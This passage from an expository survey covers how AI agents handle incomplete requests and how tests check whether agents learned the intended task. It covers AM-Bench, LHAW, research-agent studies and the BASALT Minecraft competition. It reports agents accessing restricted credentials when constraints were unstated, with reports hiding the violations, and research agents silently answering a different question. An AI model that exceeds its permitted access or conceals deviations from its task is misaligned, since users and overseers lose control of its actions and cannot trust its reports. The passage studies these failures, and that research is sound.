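Users often don't know the answer to a clarifying question. Someone who reports a bug can usually share the error message or their software version, but not the order in which the program's internal components run. Even with CLARITI, only 37% of the questions were about information missing from the short report but present in the full one. This is a rough guide to what users know, since the writer of a report may know more than they included, or may not remember what they did.

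The chance of getting no answer reduces the value of a question, but doesn't always make it a bad one. Suppose the user with two Sams might not know which one should get the salaries, perhaps because they are passing on a request from their boss. If they know with probability q, and the agent otherwise sends the document to the colleague as before, asking yields

q × 10 + (1 − q) × 1 − 1 = 9q.

Sending it at once yields 1, so asking is worthwhile if q is above one ninth. (An agent that gets no answer might do better by not sending the salaries to anyone.) For the leaflet, the question isn't worth asking even if the user is certain to know.

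People also get tired of answering as a conversation goes on, and may leave before the agent asks the question that matters most. Pranav M R and colleagues found that training a model with impatient simulated users, to teach it to ask the most valuable questions first, didn't help. These users became more likely to stop as the conversation continued. When tested with impatient users, the model trained with them recovered 65.9% of the hidden details, while the model trained with patient users recovered 69.1%.

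Unlike either kind of simulated user, real participants answered fewer questions when the questions were better, perhaps because they stopped once they felt they had said enough. An agent could therefore be wrong to treat a short conversation as a sign of an impatient user.

Simulated users are generally too cooperative. The one that answered CLARITI's questions had the full bug report. Kobalczyk and colleagues' method assumes that every answer is true, and leaves out wrong answers and "I don't know" as noise. Huang and colleagues tested their agent only with simulated users. The picture study used the same similarity scores for simulated users and people, so the two can be roughly compared. The trained model's advantage was 0.040 to 0.195 in the simulation, depending on the measure and the conditions, and 0.014 to 0.034 with people. Some of that drop is to be expected, since people wrote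 their own, fuller requests and typically answered only three questions. Even so, the drop suggests that results from simulated users alone, including those for CLARITI and CLEAT, may overstate how much the training would help real users.

Every simulated user in these studies also has a fixed goal from the start, as did the people in the picture study, who could look at the photograph whenever they liked. A real user who asks for a picture of a family at breakfast may never have thought about the table. If the agent asks what wood it is made of, they might say oak just to give an answer, and the agent would then treat oak as a firm requirement. Or they might realise that they do care about the table, and the question would have helped them decide what they want. The formulas for information gain and value leave out both possibilities, because they assume that the user's wishes exist before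 the question and stay the same after it.

When a mistake has only minor consequences, the agent can draw the picture first and ask afterwards. A user who doesn't know which wood to choose can probably still say which of two finished pictures they prefer.

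## What current agents do when a request leaves the task open

Three studies from 2026 measured how existing language-model agents, with no special training in asking questions, handle incomplete requests. In two of them, the agents mostly went ahead without asking. Some of their mistakes were obvious from the finished work, but nothing in it showed the most worrying ones.

### How the task reaches the agent

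A language model gets its task as a list of messages. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, OpenAI can add system messages, the developer of an app adds instructions, and the user types the request. People often call everything before the request the system prompt. One of these earlier messages lists the agent's tools, such as a web browser or a program that reads files, and describes each one. To use a tool, the model writes a message addressed to it. Software called a harness assembles the messages and runs the tools. It adds each tool's reply to the list and runs the model again, until the model marks its turn as finished.

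The user supplies only part of the information about the task. A tool's description may be the only place the agent could learn that a file contains passwords. When instructions conflict, OpenAI's take priority over the developer's, and the developer's over the user's. Text in a tool's output has no authority by default, so the agent shouldn't follow an instruction it finds on a web page unless someone with authority has told it to.

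### Goal, context and constraints

*AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides what an agent needs to know into three parts. The goal is the result the user wants and what counts as finished. The context is the information the agent needs to produce that result, such as which files to use and where to put the output. The constraints are what the agent may and may not do along the way. In the waterfall task, the goal is to make a waterfall and take a picture of it, the context includes the fact that throwing the snowball takes the picture, and one constraint is not to flood anyone's house.

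A request can leave any of these ambiguous, so that several readings are reasonable, or leave it out altogether. These are examples from the benchmark:

| | Complete | Ambiguous | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (summarise a file) | Count the lines and submit the number | Pick a suitable summary | Only the file's location |
| Context (write a sales report) | Use the authoritative source and submit with a named tool | Use the available sources | Nothing on which source to use or how to submit |
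| Constraint (schedule a meeting) | Don't open protected profiles or validation packets | Don't open anything clearly secret | No rule about what to open |

The researchers edited the tool descriptions as well as the requests so that the agent couldn't find the removed information there. In the complete version of the meeting task, the description of the validation packet says that the packet exposes protected credentials and isn't needed. In the ambiguous version, it says the packet is used to complete the final submission.

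### Twenty thousand runs

AM-Bench has 48 tasks adapted from two existing collections, including setting directory permissions, transcribing audio and reporting on access logs. Each has one complete version and six incomplete ones. Huang and colleagues ran five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash and Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol, and GLM-5.3) in each of four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), three times per version:

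48 tasks × 7 versions × 20 pairings × 3 runs = 20,160 runs.

Every run had a five-minute limit, and nobody answered the agents' questions. A program scored each run against the complete version of the task, including requirements the agent had never seen. Completion means the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means none of its recorded actions broke the constraints. Success requires both. All figures in the table are percentages, and the last column is an estimate of what would have happened if someone had answered the agents' questions.

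| Version | Completion | Compliance | Success | Runs that asked | Estimated success with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 | 31.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 | 36.6 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 | 34.4 |
| Context missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 | 29.1 |
| Constraint ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
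| Constraint missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 |

Completion fell by 57.2 percentage points on average when the goal was ambiguous or missing. Some of this drop was unavoidable. An agent asked for a suitable summary of a file might reasonably count the words, but fail because the hidden answer was the number of lines. An agent that stopped to ask also failed, although asking was arguably right. Agents could also fail over steps that had little to do with the result. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a report that passed every check on its output, but it failed because it hadn't listed the available tools first and had opened a preview dashboard. The drop therefore mostly reflects how much an agent needs to know the goal, and only partly how badly it behaves without one.

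Unclear context cut completion by 51.3 points. It also increased token use more than any other gap, adding an average of 66,600 tokens per run, probably because the agents searched for and compared possible sources.

### Finished work that broke the rules

When constraints were unclear, completion fell by only 2.1 points, while compliance fell by 73.0. When the constraint was missing, agents finished slightly more often than they did with complete instructions, but they broke a rule in every run they finished.

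Users can tell that something went wrong if the report is missing or on the wrong subject, but if the report is right, only the agent's action log would show that it had opened a credentials file. In the access-log task, DeepSeek V4 Pro produced twelve reports across two harnesses, half with complete instructions and half with an ambiguous constraint. The reports were byte-identical, but five of the runs had broken the restrictions.

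Anyone rating those reports would have to give all twelve the same rating, so no number of ratings would identify the constraint. The person giving feedback has to see what the agent did as well as what it produced.

The 0% success rate with missing constraints is weaker evidence against the agents than it seems, though. In the meeting task, Huang and colleagues deleted the rule, but they also told the agent to "use any readiness or validation material that appears useful" and removed the mention of credentials from the packet's description. An agent that opened the packet was roughly following the request. The guidelines for writing these versions allowed such hints, so other tasks may contain them too. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it kept a ban on clearly secret material, although its tool descriptions still made the restricted files look relevant. More than half of the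 runs with that version broke the constraints.

### What answers might have recovered

Across the six incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in about 14% of runs. They asked most often when the goal was missing and least often when the constraint was missing, which is backwards if the aim is to prevent mistakes the user won't notice. A simple explanation is that an agent with no goal has nothing to do next, while an agent with no stated constraint can proceed as usual and has to suspect that a rule exists before it can ask about it.

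Whether a model asks also depends on its harness, the software around it. Agents in NullClaw asked in 26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. NullClaw agents also asked more often when the instructions were complete, so some of their questions were probably unnecessary. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of incomplete-instruction runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often in OpenClaw than in NullClaw.

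Success on the complete tasks did not predict success on incomplete ones either. Of the five models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna had the two highest success rates with complete instructions and the two lowest with incomplete ones.

To estimate what answers would have been worth, the researchers replaced the result of every run that asked with the same agent's average on the complete version of the task:

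estimated success = (1 − C) × J + C × F,

where C is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it didn't, J is 1 if the run succeeded and 0 if it failed, and F is the agent's success rate over its three complete runs. If an agent asked a question and failed, but succeeded in two of its three complete runs, its score rises from 0 to 0.67. A run without a question keeps its original score.

By this estimate, answers would have raised success by 24.1 points when the goal was missing, but by only about 3 points when the constraint was missing or ambiguous. Missing goals would then do less harm than ambiguous ones, because agents ask more questions when the gap is obvious.

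These estimates are optimistic about how much the agents' questions could have helped. They assume that one reply would restore everything the researchers had removed, whatever the question was about, and that the agent would then work as well as if it had known from the start. They also disregard any violations before the question and the burden of the conversation. But they leave out questions the agents could have asked and didn't. When the constraint was missing, runs in which the agent asked a question accounted for only 4.2% of the failures that complete instructions could have prevented.

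### Longer tasks with someone to ask

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee et al., 2026) gave agents a simulated user who answered their questions. Its tasks came from three benchmarks: MCP-Atlas, which tests the use of many different tools; TheAgentCompany, a simulated software company; and SWE-Bench Pro, which consists of repairs to real code. A language model identified pieces of information in each request and deleted one or two. *LHAW* then ran agents on the altered requests to see whether the deletions mattered, and kept 285 variants. Agents always failed on some variants, had mixed results on others, and reliably worked out what was missing in the rest.

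In the main experiment, agents could question a simulated user through a tool called ask_user. The simulated user could see the original request but answered only questions about the parts deleted from it. The table shows the percentage of attempts in which each model used the tool at least once.

| Model | MCP-Atlas | TheAgentCompany | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 87 | 81 |
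| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 48 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 | 79 | 11 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63 | 18 | 12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 32 | 0 |

Letting agents ask questions helped a great deal on MCP-Atlas. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% of the incomplete tasks in at least one of three attempts when it couldn't ask, and 78% when it could. GPT-5.2 went from 42% to 74%. Both models had solved the complete version of every task, so AM-Bench's assumption of full recovery looks optimistic. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the shortfall, because Pu and colleagues chose tasks that these models could already solve, and neither model asked in every attempt. On TheAgentCompany, the gains from allowing questions were only 4 to 7 points.

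GPT-5.2 gained the most from asking questions on SWE-Bench Pro, where its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. However, a language model acting as judge found unnecessary questions in 38% of the attempts in which GPT-5.2 asked any. Sonnet 4.5 solved 79% of the same tasks without asking, more than any other model, and gained nothing from being able to ask.

GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than GPT-5.2, asked in only 13.2% of AM-Bench's incomplete runs. The tasks differ, but the most likely reason for the gap is the ask_user tool, because giving an agent a tool with that name implies that someone is there to answer.

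A sentence or two in the system prompt can have a similar effect. Pu and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was present and waiting to answer, or that the user was very busy and that it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. With the first prompt, it asked 266 questions over 300 attempts, and the answers raised the share of intermediate checks it passed by 25.6 points. With the second, it asked 124 questions, and the answers raised the share by 16.7 points. It also asked most about the gaps that mattered most.

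The researchers threw out variants in which the deletion had produced a different but sensible task, as when a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users. That is reasonable in a test of whether agents ask questions, since nothing in the new request gives the agent a reason to ask. But real users also leave out details this way, and an agent that is good at spotting incomplete requests would still give them the wrong list.

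### Research agents that answer a different question

Research agents search the web and write long reports with citations. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, began with three junior researchers who used one such agent, DR Tulu, for their own work over two weeks. When an answer disappointed them, they rewrote the question. Of 203 rewritten questions, 176 added information. The most common addition was the scope of the question, such as a period or a population, followed by the right technical term and then preferences about the answer.

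The study then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three research benchmarks and gave both versions to DR Tulu, Tongyi DeepResearch and GPT-5.4 with search tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded every answer on how well it met the needs behind the complete question. With all three kinds of information removed, scores fell by 60% to 65% on ResearchQA and by 26% to 53% on the other two benchmarks.

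Removing all three kinds of information from the questions barely changed how accurate the citations were, at least for the two agents whose citations Wen and colleagues could check. On average, 51% of the documents DR Tulu cited supported its claims, compared with 50% for the complete questions. For GPT-5.4, the average was 69%, compared with 71%. But the reports were often about a different subject, which checking the references wouldn't reveal. One question concerned a drug, inhaled as a mist, for bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.42.

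The researchers sorted the agents' responses into three groups: those that asked the user, those that stated an assumption and went ahead, and those with no sign that the agent had noticed a gap. These are the percentages for ResearchQA with all three kinds of information removed:

| Agent | Asked | Stated an assumption | No sign of noticing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DR Tulu | 0.2 | 12.6 | 87.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with tools | 18.1 | 7.6 | 74.3 |
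| Tongyi DeepResearch | 1.2 | 6.0 | 92.8 |

Agents stated assumptions more often on DeepResearch Bench, where DR Tulu did so in 51% of its responses. A model classified the responses, and its labels agreed closely with people's on a sample of 192. The model could judge only what the agents wrote, so an agent that noticed a gap in the request but didn't mention it would count as not noticing, and the user couldn't tell the difference either.

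Stating an assumption didn't seem to help. In three of the four kinds of incomplete question, answers with a stated assumption lost more quality than answers without one. But this doesn't show that stating assumptions is harmful, because agents probably did it when more information was missing, as Wen and colleagues suggest. The reports were also scored before a user could read the assumption and correct it, and allowing that correction is the main reason to state one.

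### What OpenAI tells its models

OpenAI tells its models that, in general, they should respond to an unclear request with an answer that works under several readings or make a safe guess, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". It also tells them to assume that users want what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. When a model can act in the world and the user's goals are unclear, OpenAI wants it to lean towards caution and limit the harm a misunderstanding could do, especially if the model couldn't undo that harm.

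For longer jobs, OpenAI requires an agreed scope that covers what the agent may do, what side effects are acceptable and when it must stop and check. In its example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model replies with a list that includes non-stop flights, a hotel near Canary Wharf and a budget of $4,000. It asks once for approval before it books anything. OpenAI also warns against asking too often, because users who have to confirm every small step may start to confirm everything automatically.

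These rules date from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but mention no changes to the rules on asking or scope.

Measured behaviour falls short of this in two ways. GPT-5.4 neither asked nor stated an assumption in 55% to 74% of its responses to the least complete research questions. A guess is acceptable when the result is only a report, but a reader can't correct a guess the model never mentions. The gap is wider for constraints. OpenAI wants an agent's scope to include no more access than the job needs and to settle the most important uncertainties. When constraints were missing from AM-Bench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol asked in 0.7% to 9.7% of runs, depending on the harness, and no run by any model both finished the task and stayed within the rules.

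This doesn't prove that the models disobeyed their instructions, because "as appropriate" leaves a lot to the model's judgement and some of the benchmark's requests encouraged the behaviour it penalised. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also describes the Model Spec as a target that the company's models don't yet fully meet. It gives several reasons, including that training can't cover every situation and that a model may do the right thing in training for the wrong reason.

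### Proceeding on a sensible default

These studies arguably expect too many questions, since people use agents to save time and a good human assistant fills most gaps without asking. The evidence partly supports this objection. On one benchmark, ScholarQA-Bench, removing the user's preferences about the answer made no significant difference to any of the three research agents, so asking about those preferences would have wasted time. Agents can also find some missing information themselves. For example, an agent repairing a program can read the rest of the code, and should usually do that before it interrupts anyone.

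Searching the environment works best when the request leaves out context, because the right file exists somewhere and the agent may be able to recognise it. It helps much less when the request leaves out a goal, such as the waterfall, that nothing in the environment reveals.

For constraints, a default would be enough, as the objection says, but the agents had the wrong one. They tended to use whatever was available and looked relevant. With complete instructions, they finished 77% of tasks and almost never touched the restricted material, so they didn't need it. An agent that opened only what the job required would have avoided most of the violations without asking anything. Developers could change the agents' default more easily than they could teach an agent to suspect unstated rules. Until they do, Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may open and change, then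 what result they want.

It is better for an agent to state an assumption and go ahead when the user will see the assumption in time and can easily reverse the results. Suppose someone asks for a report on a drug and then goes to bed. If the agent stops to ask which patients they mean, they will have no report in the morning. If it assumes adults and says so in the first line, they will have one that is probably right, and at worst they will lose a few minutes of reading and the cost of the search. But the agent shouldn't guess which of two Sams to send the salaries to, because the user can't take them back.

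An assumption about the task is more useful to the user if the agent states it early. Someone who finds it on the last page of a long report has already spent time that an earlier statement could have saved. When GPT-5.4 Thinking came to ChatGPT in March 2026, OpenAI had it show a plan at the start so that the user could redirect it while it worked. Checking the plan takes almost no effort if the plan is right. If the agent hasn't noticed a gap in the request, the plan helps only if the user reads it and spots what is missing.

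## Testing whether an agent has learned the intended task

AM-Bench could count an agent's mistakes because it started with a complete written request and then deleted parts of it. Nobody has a complete version of "take a scenic picture" that a program could check. A test for a task like this needs another standard of success, and it must also show that the agent learned the task from its user's feedback and not from another source.

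### Hiding a reward that already exists

The common test judges an agent by a known reward function, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. A researcher takes a benchmark that has one, such as an Atari game, hides the reward from the agent, trains the agent on feedback instead, and then scores it with the hidden reward. The test takes few resources, and anyone can repeat it. It also helps researchers find faults, as when Tien and colleagues used the true reward to show that robots trained with accurate reward models still failed. They could not have shown this without it.

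A high score is weak evidence that an agent can learn what a person wants. The agent may have picked up the goal from the environment, as the curiosity-driven Atari agents did, and the Hopper that only learned to stay upright.

The researcher can also leak the hidden reward by accident. Every learning algorithm has settings, such as how much it changes after each example, and researchers usually try many and keep the ones that work best. Here the best settings are those that earn the highest hidden reward, so choosing them lets the hidden reward shape the agent. A developer whose user wants a waterfall has no hidden reward to choose settings with. Shah suspects that choosing settings this way makes learning from feedback look better than it is. He compares it to overestimates of how well language models learn from a few examples, which arose because researchers had used large sets of examples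 to choose the prompts.

Finally, tests often use a program instead of a person to give feedback. Shah and colleagues suggest generating comparisons from the hidden rewards with the Boltzmann model, but only for quick checks of an algorithm. If the algorithm assumes the same model when it interprets the comparisons, its model of the human is exactly right in the test but won't be with a real user.

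Simulated demonstrations have a similar problem. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, summarised in Shah's newsletter, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues found that the best training objective differed between human demonstrations and those by agents trained on the true reward. People stop to think, for example, so at the same point in a task they sometimes act and sometimes do nothing.

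### How BASALT works without a reward

The BASALT organisers left out the hidden reward altogether. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the procedure:

1. The organisers publish a task description in plain English, a Minecraft environment with no reward, and recordings of people doing the task.
2. Each team trains one agent for each of the four tasks, by almost any method.
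3. The organisers run the agents in new worlds and record videos.
4. A judge who has read the description watches videos of two agents in the same world and decides which did the task better.
5. A rating system, TrueSkill, turns thousands of these verdicts into a rating for each agent on each task.
6. The organisers put the ratings for the four tasks on a common scale and average them.
7. They inspect the leading teams' code and retrain their agents, with up to four days of computing and ten hours of live human feedback, to check that the agents come out much the same.

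TrueSkill rates agents much as chess players are rated. It estimates each agent's skill from its wins and losses and tracks how uncertain that estimate is, so a new agent's rating changes faster than an established one's.

To put the tasks on a common scale, the organisers convert a rating x to

(x − μ) / max(σ, 1),

where μ is the mean of the ratings on that task and σ is their standard deviation. Suppose the agents all build equally bad houses, and σ is only 0.1. Dividing by σ would give a team that was 0.2 above the mean a score of 2, which could decide the competition even though the judges could barely tell the agents apart. With the minimum of 1 in the denominator, the team gets 0.2.

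The organisers needed human judges because any automatic score could also serve as a reward function. Some automatic measures are still useful. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), which turns the competition into a permanent benchmark, points out that an agent that never places a block has almost certainly failed to build a pen. It suggests monitoring measures such as the number of blocks placed during training, but warns against training on them, since an agent could raise that number by placing blocks anywhere. A rough score can be a fair test as long as nobody tries to maximise it, but teams competing for a prize will maximise whatever score decides the winner.

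The organisers also had a practical reason. Shah says they could have scored agents using the simulator's internal state, which participants weren't allowed to use, but they didn't think of any tasks that could be scored this way that they liked as much.

### The 2021 and 2022 competitions

About 300 people registered in 2021, and ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. These are the normalised scores of the top three teams and of the organisers' baseline, which copied the recorded actions:

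| Task | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Animal pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

The three teams used different methods and did best on different tasks. KAIROS wrote a program that switched between learned and hand-written behaviours, guided by a classifier trained on about 82,000 labelled images. Obsidian trained its agent only on the recorded demonstrations and gave it a memory, which helped it stay near its waterfall and end the task there. NotYourRL combined imitation with a learned reward. Hardly any team made progress on building the house, and even the agents that were best at finding caves succeeded far less often than people do. None of the top teams used live human feedback, although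 the organisers had budgeted for it.

In 2021, the NotYourRL team trained a reward model that predicted which of two clips had the better label with over 80% accuracy on every task. Training the agent on this reward didn't visibly improve it, and the team left the reward model out of its final submission. The team had run short of time, so it had used a program to generate the labels from three rules. The program always ranked clips of a person above clips of the agent, always ranked clips of the agent above clips of random play, and ranked later clips above earlier ones.

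None of these rules mentions water, fences or caves. A reward model could follow the first two by learning to recognise smooth, purposeful movement, which people show whatever they are doing. Its accuracy therefore showed that it had learned the labels, which contained very little information about the task. The team never collected real preferences, so the case is not evidence against learning from them. Shah and colleagues think real preferences would most likely have helped.

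In 2022, the teams could start from VPT, a model that OpenAI had trained on many hours of Minecraft play and that could already walk around and explore. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give these scores, which also include two expert players and an agent that acted at random:

| Task | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp (first place) | UniTeam (second place) | Imitation baseline | Random |
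|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
| Waterfall | 2.42 | 1.94 | 1.21 | −0.10 | −0.23 | −1.29 |
| Animal pen | 2.46 | 2.52 | 0.28 | 0.02 | −0.19 | −1.14 |
| House | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.11 | 0.04 | −0.42 | −1.16 |
| Average | 2.43 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.13 | −0.32 | −1.35 |

The best agent scored about halfway between the weaker human and the midpoint of the baseline and random-play scores. Its score of 0.73 doesn't show that it was better than KAIROS, which scored 0.67 the year before, because each score depends on which other agents took part.

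GoUp's win is weak evidence that an agent can work out a task from feedback. Its team members read the descriptions, decided what each task needed and hard-coded much of it, including fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. They also labelled thousands of images to train detectors to find the right places. In the broad sense, that code is very informative human feedback. But it came from experts who spent months on four known tasks, and the house-building script would not help with a fifth task.

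KAIROS entered again with a method that learned from demonstrations and from people's live comparisons of the agent's behaviour, which was much closer to the competition's aim. It scored −0.36, slightly worse than the baseline, but received a research prize. Milani and colleagues acknowledge this tension between a competition's aim and what it measures. They chose to allow any method and reward interesting ones separately, because strict rules take a lot of work to write and enforce. Another option would be to reveal the tasks only after the teams had fixed their training code.

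### The same tasks in 2026

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a new agent, Mirror, on the same four tasks. Mirror has a planner that generates a short video of what a good player would see next. The planner was trained on nearly 3,000 hours of Minecraft video and then on the BASALT recordings for one task. A second network chooses the key presses and mouse movements to produce what the video shows. This network learns from the effects of its own actions as it tries to follow the planner's videos, with no reward and, in the main version, no record of which keys people pressed. The table shows how often each agent succeeded.

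| Agent | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 82% | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Mirror, trained on people's key presses | 91% | 45% | 0% | 0% |
| Four vision-language-action models | 36–45% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GoUp (2022) | 36% | 36% | 18% | 91% |
| People | 95% | 100% | 95% | 100% |

There were only 11 test worlds, so the result in one world changes an agent's success rate by 9 percentage points, and the two versions of Mirror differ by only one waterfall. But Mirror is clearly better than earlier learning agents at finding caves, and it is the first to make any waterfalls in this test without scripted actions. No learning agent in the comparison built a pen or a house.

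These percentages come from success criteria rather than human judges. For the waterfall task, an agent succeeds if it places the water and ends the episode with the waterfall in view. Ryu and colleagues quote a task description that asks for a "beautiful" waterfall and an "aesthetic" picture, but their criterion omits both qualities to keep the comparison fair. Mirror made and photographed a waterfall in 36% of the worlds, but a user might have liked the picture in fewer of them.

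The choice of criterion matters for GoUp too. The judges in 2022 thought it made waterfalls nearly as reliably as people but chose poor locations and took poor pictures. Under Ryu and colleagues' criterion, it succeeds only 36% of the time. They observe that the agent sometimes places the water and then freezes once it is underwater.

### Mistaken task or missing skill

The main weakness of all these scores is that a low one doesn't show whether the agent misunderstood the task or lacked the skill to do it. Several kinds of agent scored 0% on the waterfall task, but Ryu and colleagues report that they failed in different ways. Agents trained to copy people's actions drifted into situations unlike any in their training, which suggests a lack of skill. The vision-language-action models struggled to follow the task description, so they may have been doing something else. A developer would need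 quite different fixes for these problems.

Asking judges more specific questions helps somewhat. In *BEDD*, judges said which agent did better overall and also answered questions such as which chose the better location and which seemed more human. GoUp's agent did reasonably well at searching likely areas for caves but still had trouble finding them, so Milani and colleagues suspect that its cave detector was at fault. They also recommend checking that the random agent does badly on every question except the one about causing harm. But when an agent takes an ugly picture, judges' answers about the picture's quality don't show whether the agent ignored the word "scenic" or doesn't know how to frame a view.

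A better approach is to run the same agent several times and change only what it knows about the task. The first run to add is a control with complete instructions. AM-Bench did this for its language-model agents, and *Can Current Agents Close the Discovery-to-Application Gap?* (2026) ran coding agents on Minecraft construction tasks with and without a hint. An agent that fails even with complete instructions probably lacks the skill. *EviCraft* (2026), another Minecraft benchmark, found something similar for missing facts about the world. In one of its conditions, agents reached their targets sooner but still completed few tasks because they were bad at the fighting that followed.

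The instructions should add only information about what the user wants, not how to do it. A hint such as "select the bucket, face the edge and right-click" would teach the agent a skill as well as name the task. For an agent that can't read, the equivalent control is to provide a correct reward, where one exists, or access to the goal itself. Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, let their building agents see the plan of the house.

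The test also needs a run without the feedback, because an agent may succeed by accident or because the goal is apparent from the environment. An agent that wanders for three minutes will sometimes walk into a cave. The vision-language-action models found caves in up to 45% of the worlds and succeeded at no other task, so it would help to know how often they enter caves without being asked.

Suppose an agent tries a task in 100 worlds and succeeds 10 times without feedback, 30 times with feedback and 80 times with complete instructions. Feedback accounts for about 20 of the 30 successes. Of the 70 failures with feedback, about 20 come from lack of skill, since the agent fails that often even with complete instructions, and about 50 come from not having identified the task. If the agent had succeeded only 35 times with complete instructions, lack of skill would explain about 65 of the 70 failures,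 and not having identified the task would explain about 5. These figures are rough because demonstrations can teach a skill and a task at the same time.

A tester can find out which of the two goals the agent learned from the feedback by putting it in situations where the goals require different actions, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin in CoinRun. The waterfall baseline learned to go near waterfalls but rarely made one. Placing it between a natural waterfall and a bare cliff would distinguish "photograph a waterfall" from "make one". But the tester has to think of the rival goal first, and surprising goals are the hardest to anticipate.

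Giving the agent different instructions in the same world is a useful test even when nobody has guessed what it might do wrong. Ryu and colleagues tested Mirror with ten short written instructions in two unfamiliar worlds, and it succeeded in 64% of its attempts. In one of the worlds, a woodland, they told it to swim, chop down a tree, climb a hill or dig. It succeeded in every attempt at chopping down a tree and 90% of its attempts at digging. When it had the same planner and instructions but a second network trained only on random movement, it never succeeded at either task there. Since only the second network had changed, the difference must be one of skill.

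In the same experiment, the less skilled version entered the cave in 90% of its attempts, compared with 50% for the better one, so walking into that cave may not have taken much understanding. The tester should also count how often an agent enters the cave when the instruction is to mine stone or place blocks.

### What human judging costs and misses

Human judging is slow. In the 2022 competition, 65 people spent 273 hours making 3,049 usable comparisons, or more than five minutes per comparison. In their proposal, Shah and colleagues estimated that judging would cost about $100 per submission, so they planned to pay judges only at the end. Until then, a public leaderboard relied on volunteers and participants. It collected too few comparisons, and its ranking was completely different from the final one. Without a reward function, teams also found it hard to tell whether a change had improved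 their agent.

Milani and colleagues reduce the cost by publishing the 2022 comparisons together with the videos. A researcher with a new agent can have people compare it with 17 recorded players and agents without paying to repeat the old comparisons. The dataset also contains 361 hours of demonstrations, so researchers can use it both to train an agent and to test it.

Shah distinguishes replicating human judgments exactly, which nobody can do, from reproducing them. A second group of judges should give similar numbers, though not the same ones. That seems a reasonable standard for telling people from agents, or a good agent from a bad one. It is harder to meet when a contest is close, and the organisers say that another round of judging in 2021 could have changed the order of the top three.

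The quality of the judging also depends on who does it. In 2021, judges called 80% of comparisons a draw. In 2022, this fell to 28–44%, depending on the task. The agents had improved, but the organisers had also moved from a small group of contractors to a crowdsourcing site, where they tested people's knowledge of Minecraft and asked them to explain each choice in writing. They threw out 417 answers, about 12% of the total, mostly because the explanations were copied or irrelevant.

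A more serious problem is that judges see only what the agent's camera shows. The animal pen and house tasks tell the agent not to harm the village, but an agent that traps a villager behind it and never turns round may look harmless. The house task asks for a slow tour of the walls and roof, which helps the judge but also gives the agent an incentive to focus mostly on the outside. The same weakness let AM-Bench's agents produce identical reports whether or not they broke the rules. Recording everything the agent did, as well as its view, would fix part of the problem.

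Shah and colleagues weren't very worried about biased judges, because participants in a competition should aim for whatever the judges will prefer. They added that in real applications it would matter whether the judges' opinions match what is valuable. Even with perfect judges, BASALT measures how well an agent satisfies strangers who have read a paragraph of instructions. The person who wrote the instructions may have wanted something else, and a user may prefer a different kind of waterfall than the judges do.

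### Rubrics and model judges

Recent work replaces most of the judging with language models. Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward*, use this approach to train a model that writes small web applications, a task with many acceptable results and no simple check for success. People first decide on general principles: what a good rubric looks like, which kinds of requirement matter most and how serious each kind of fault is. The rest is automatic:

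1. A language model expands the user's request into a full specification and fills important gaps with simple defaults.
2. It breaks the specification down into a rubric, a list of requirements that a judge can check one by one.
3. The model in training receives the expanded request and writes the application.
4. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, reads the code and lists its faults, without running it.
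5. A formula turns the faults into a reward.

An application that can't run gets at most 0.1. For one that can, the reward is

0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − P),

where P is the sum of the penalties, capped just below 1. Leaving out a core feature costs 0.35, and a minor flaw in how something looks costs 0.02. An application with one fault of each kind gets 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.63 ≈ 0.70.

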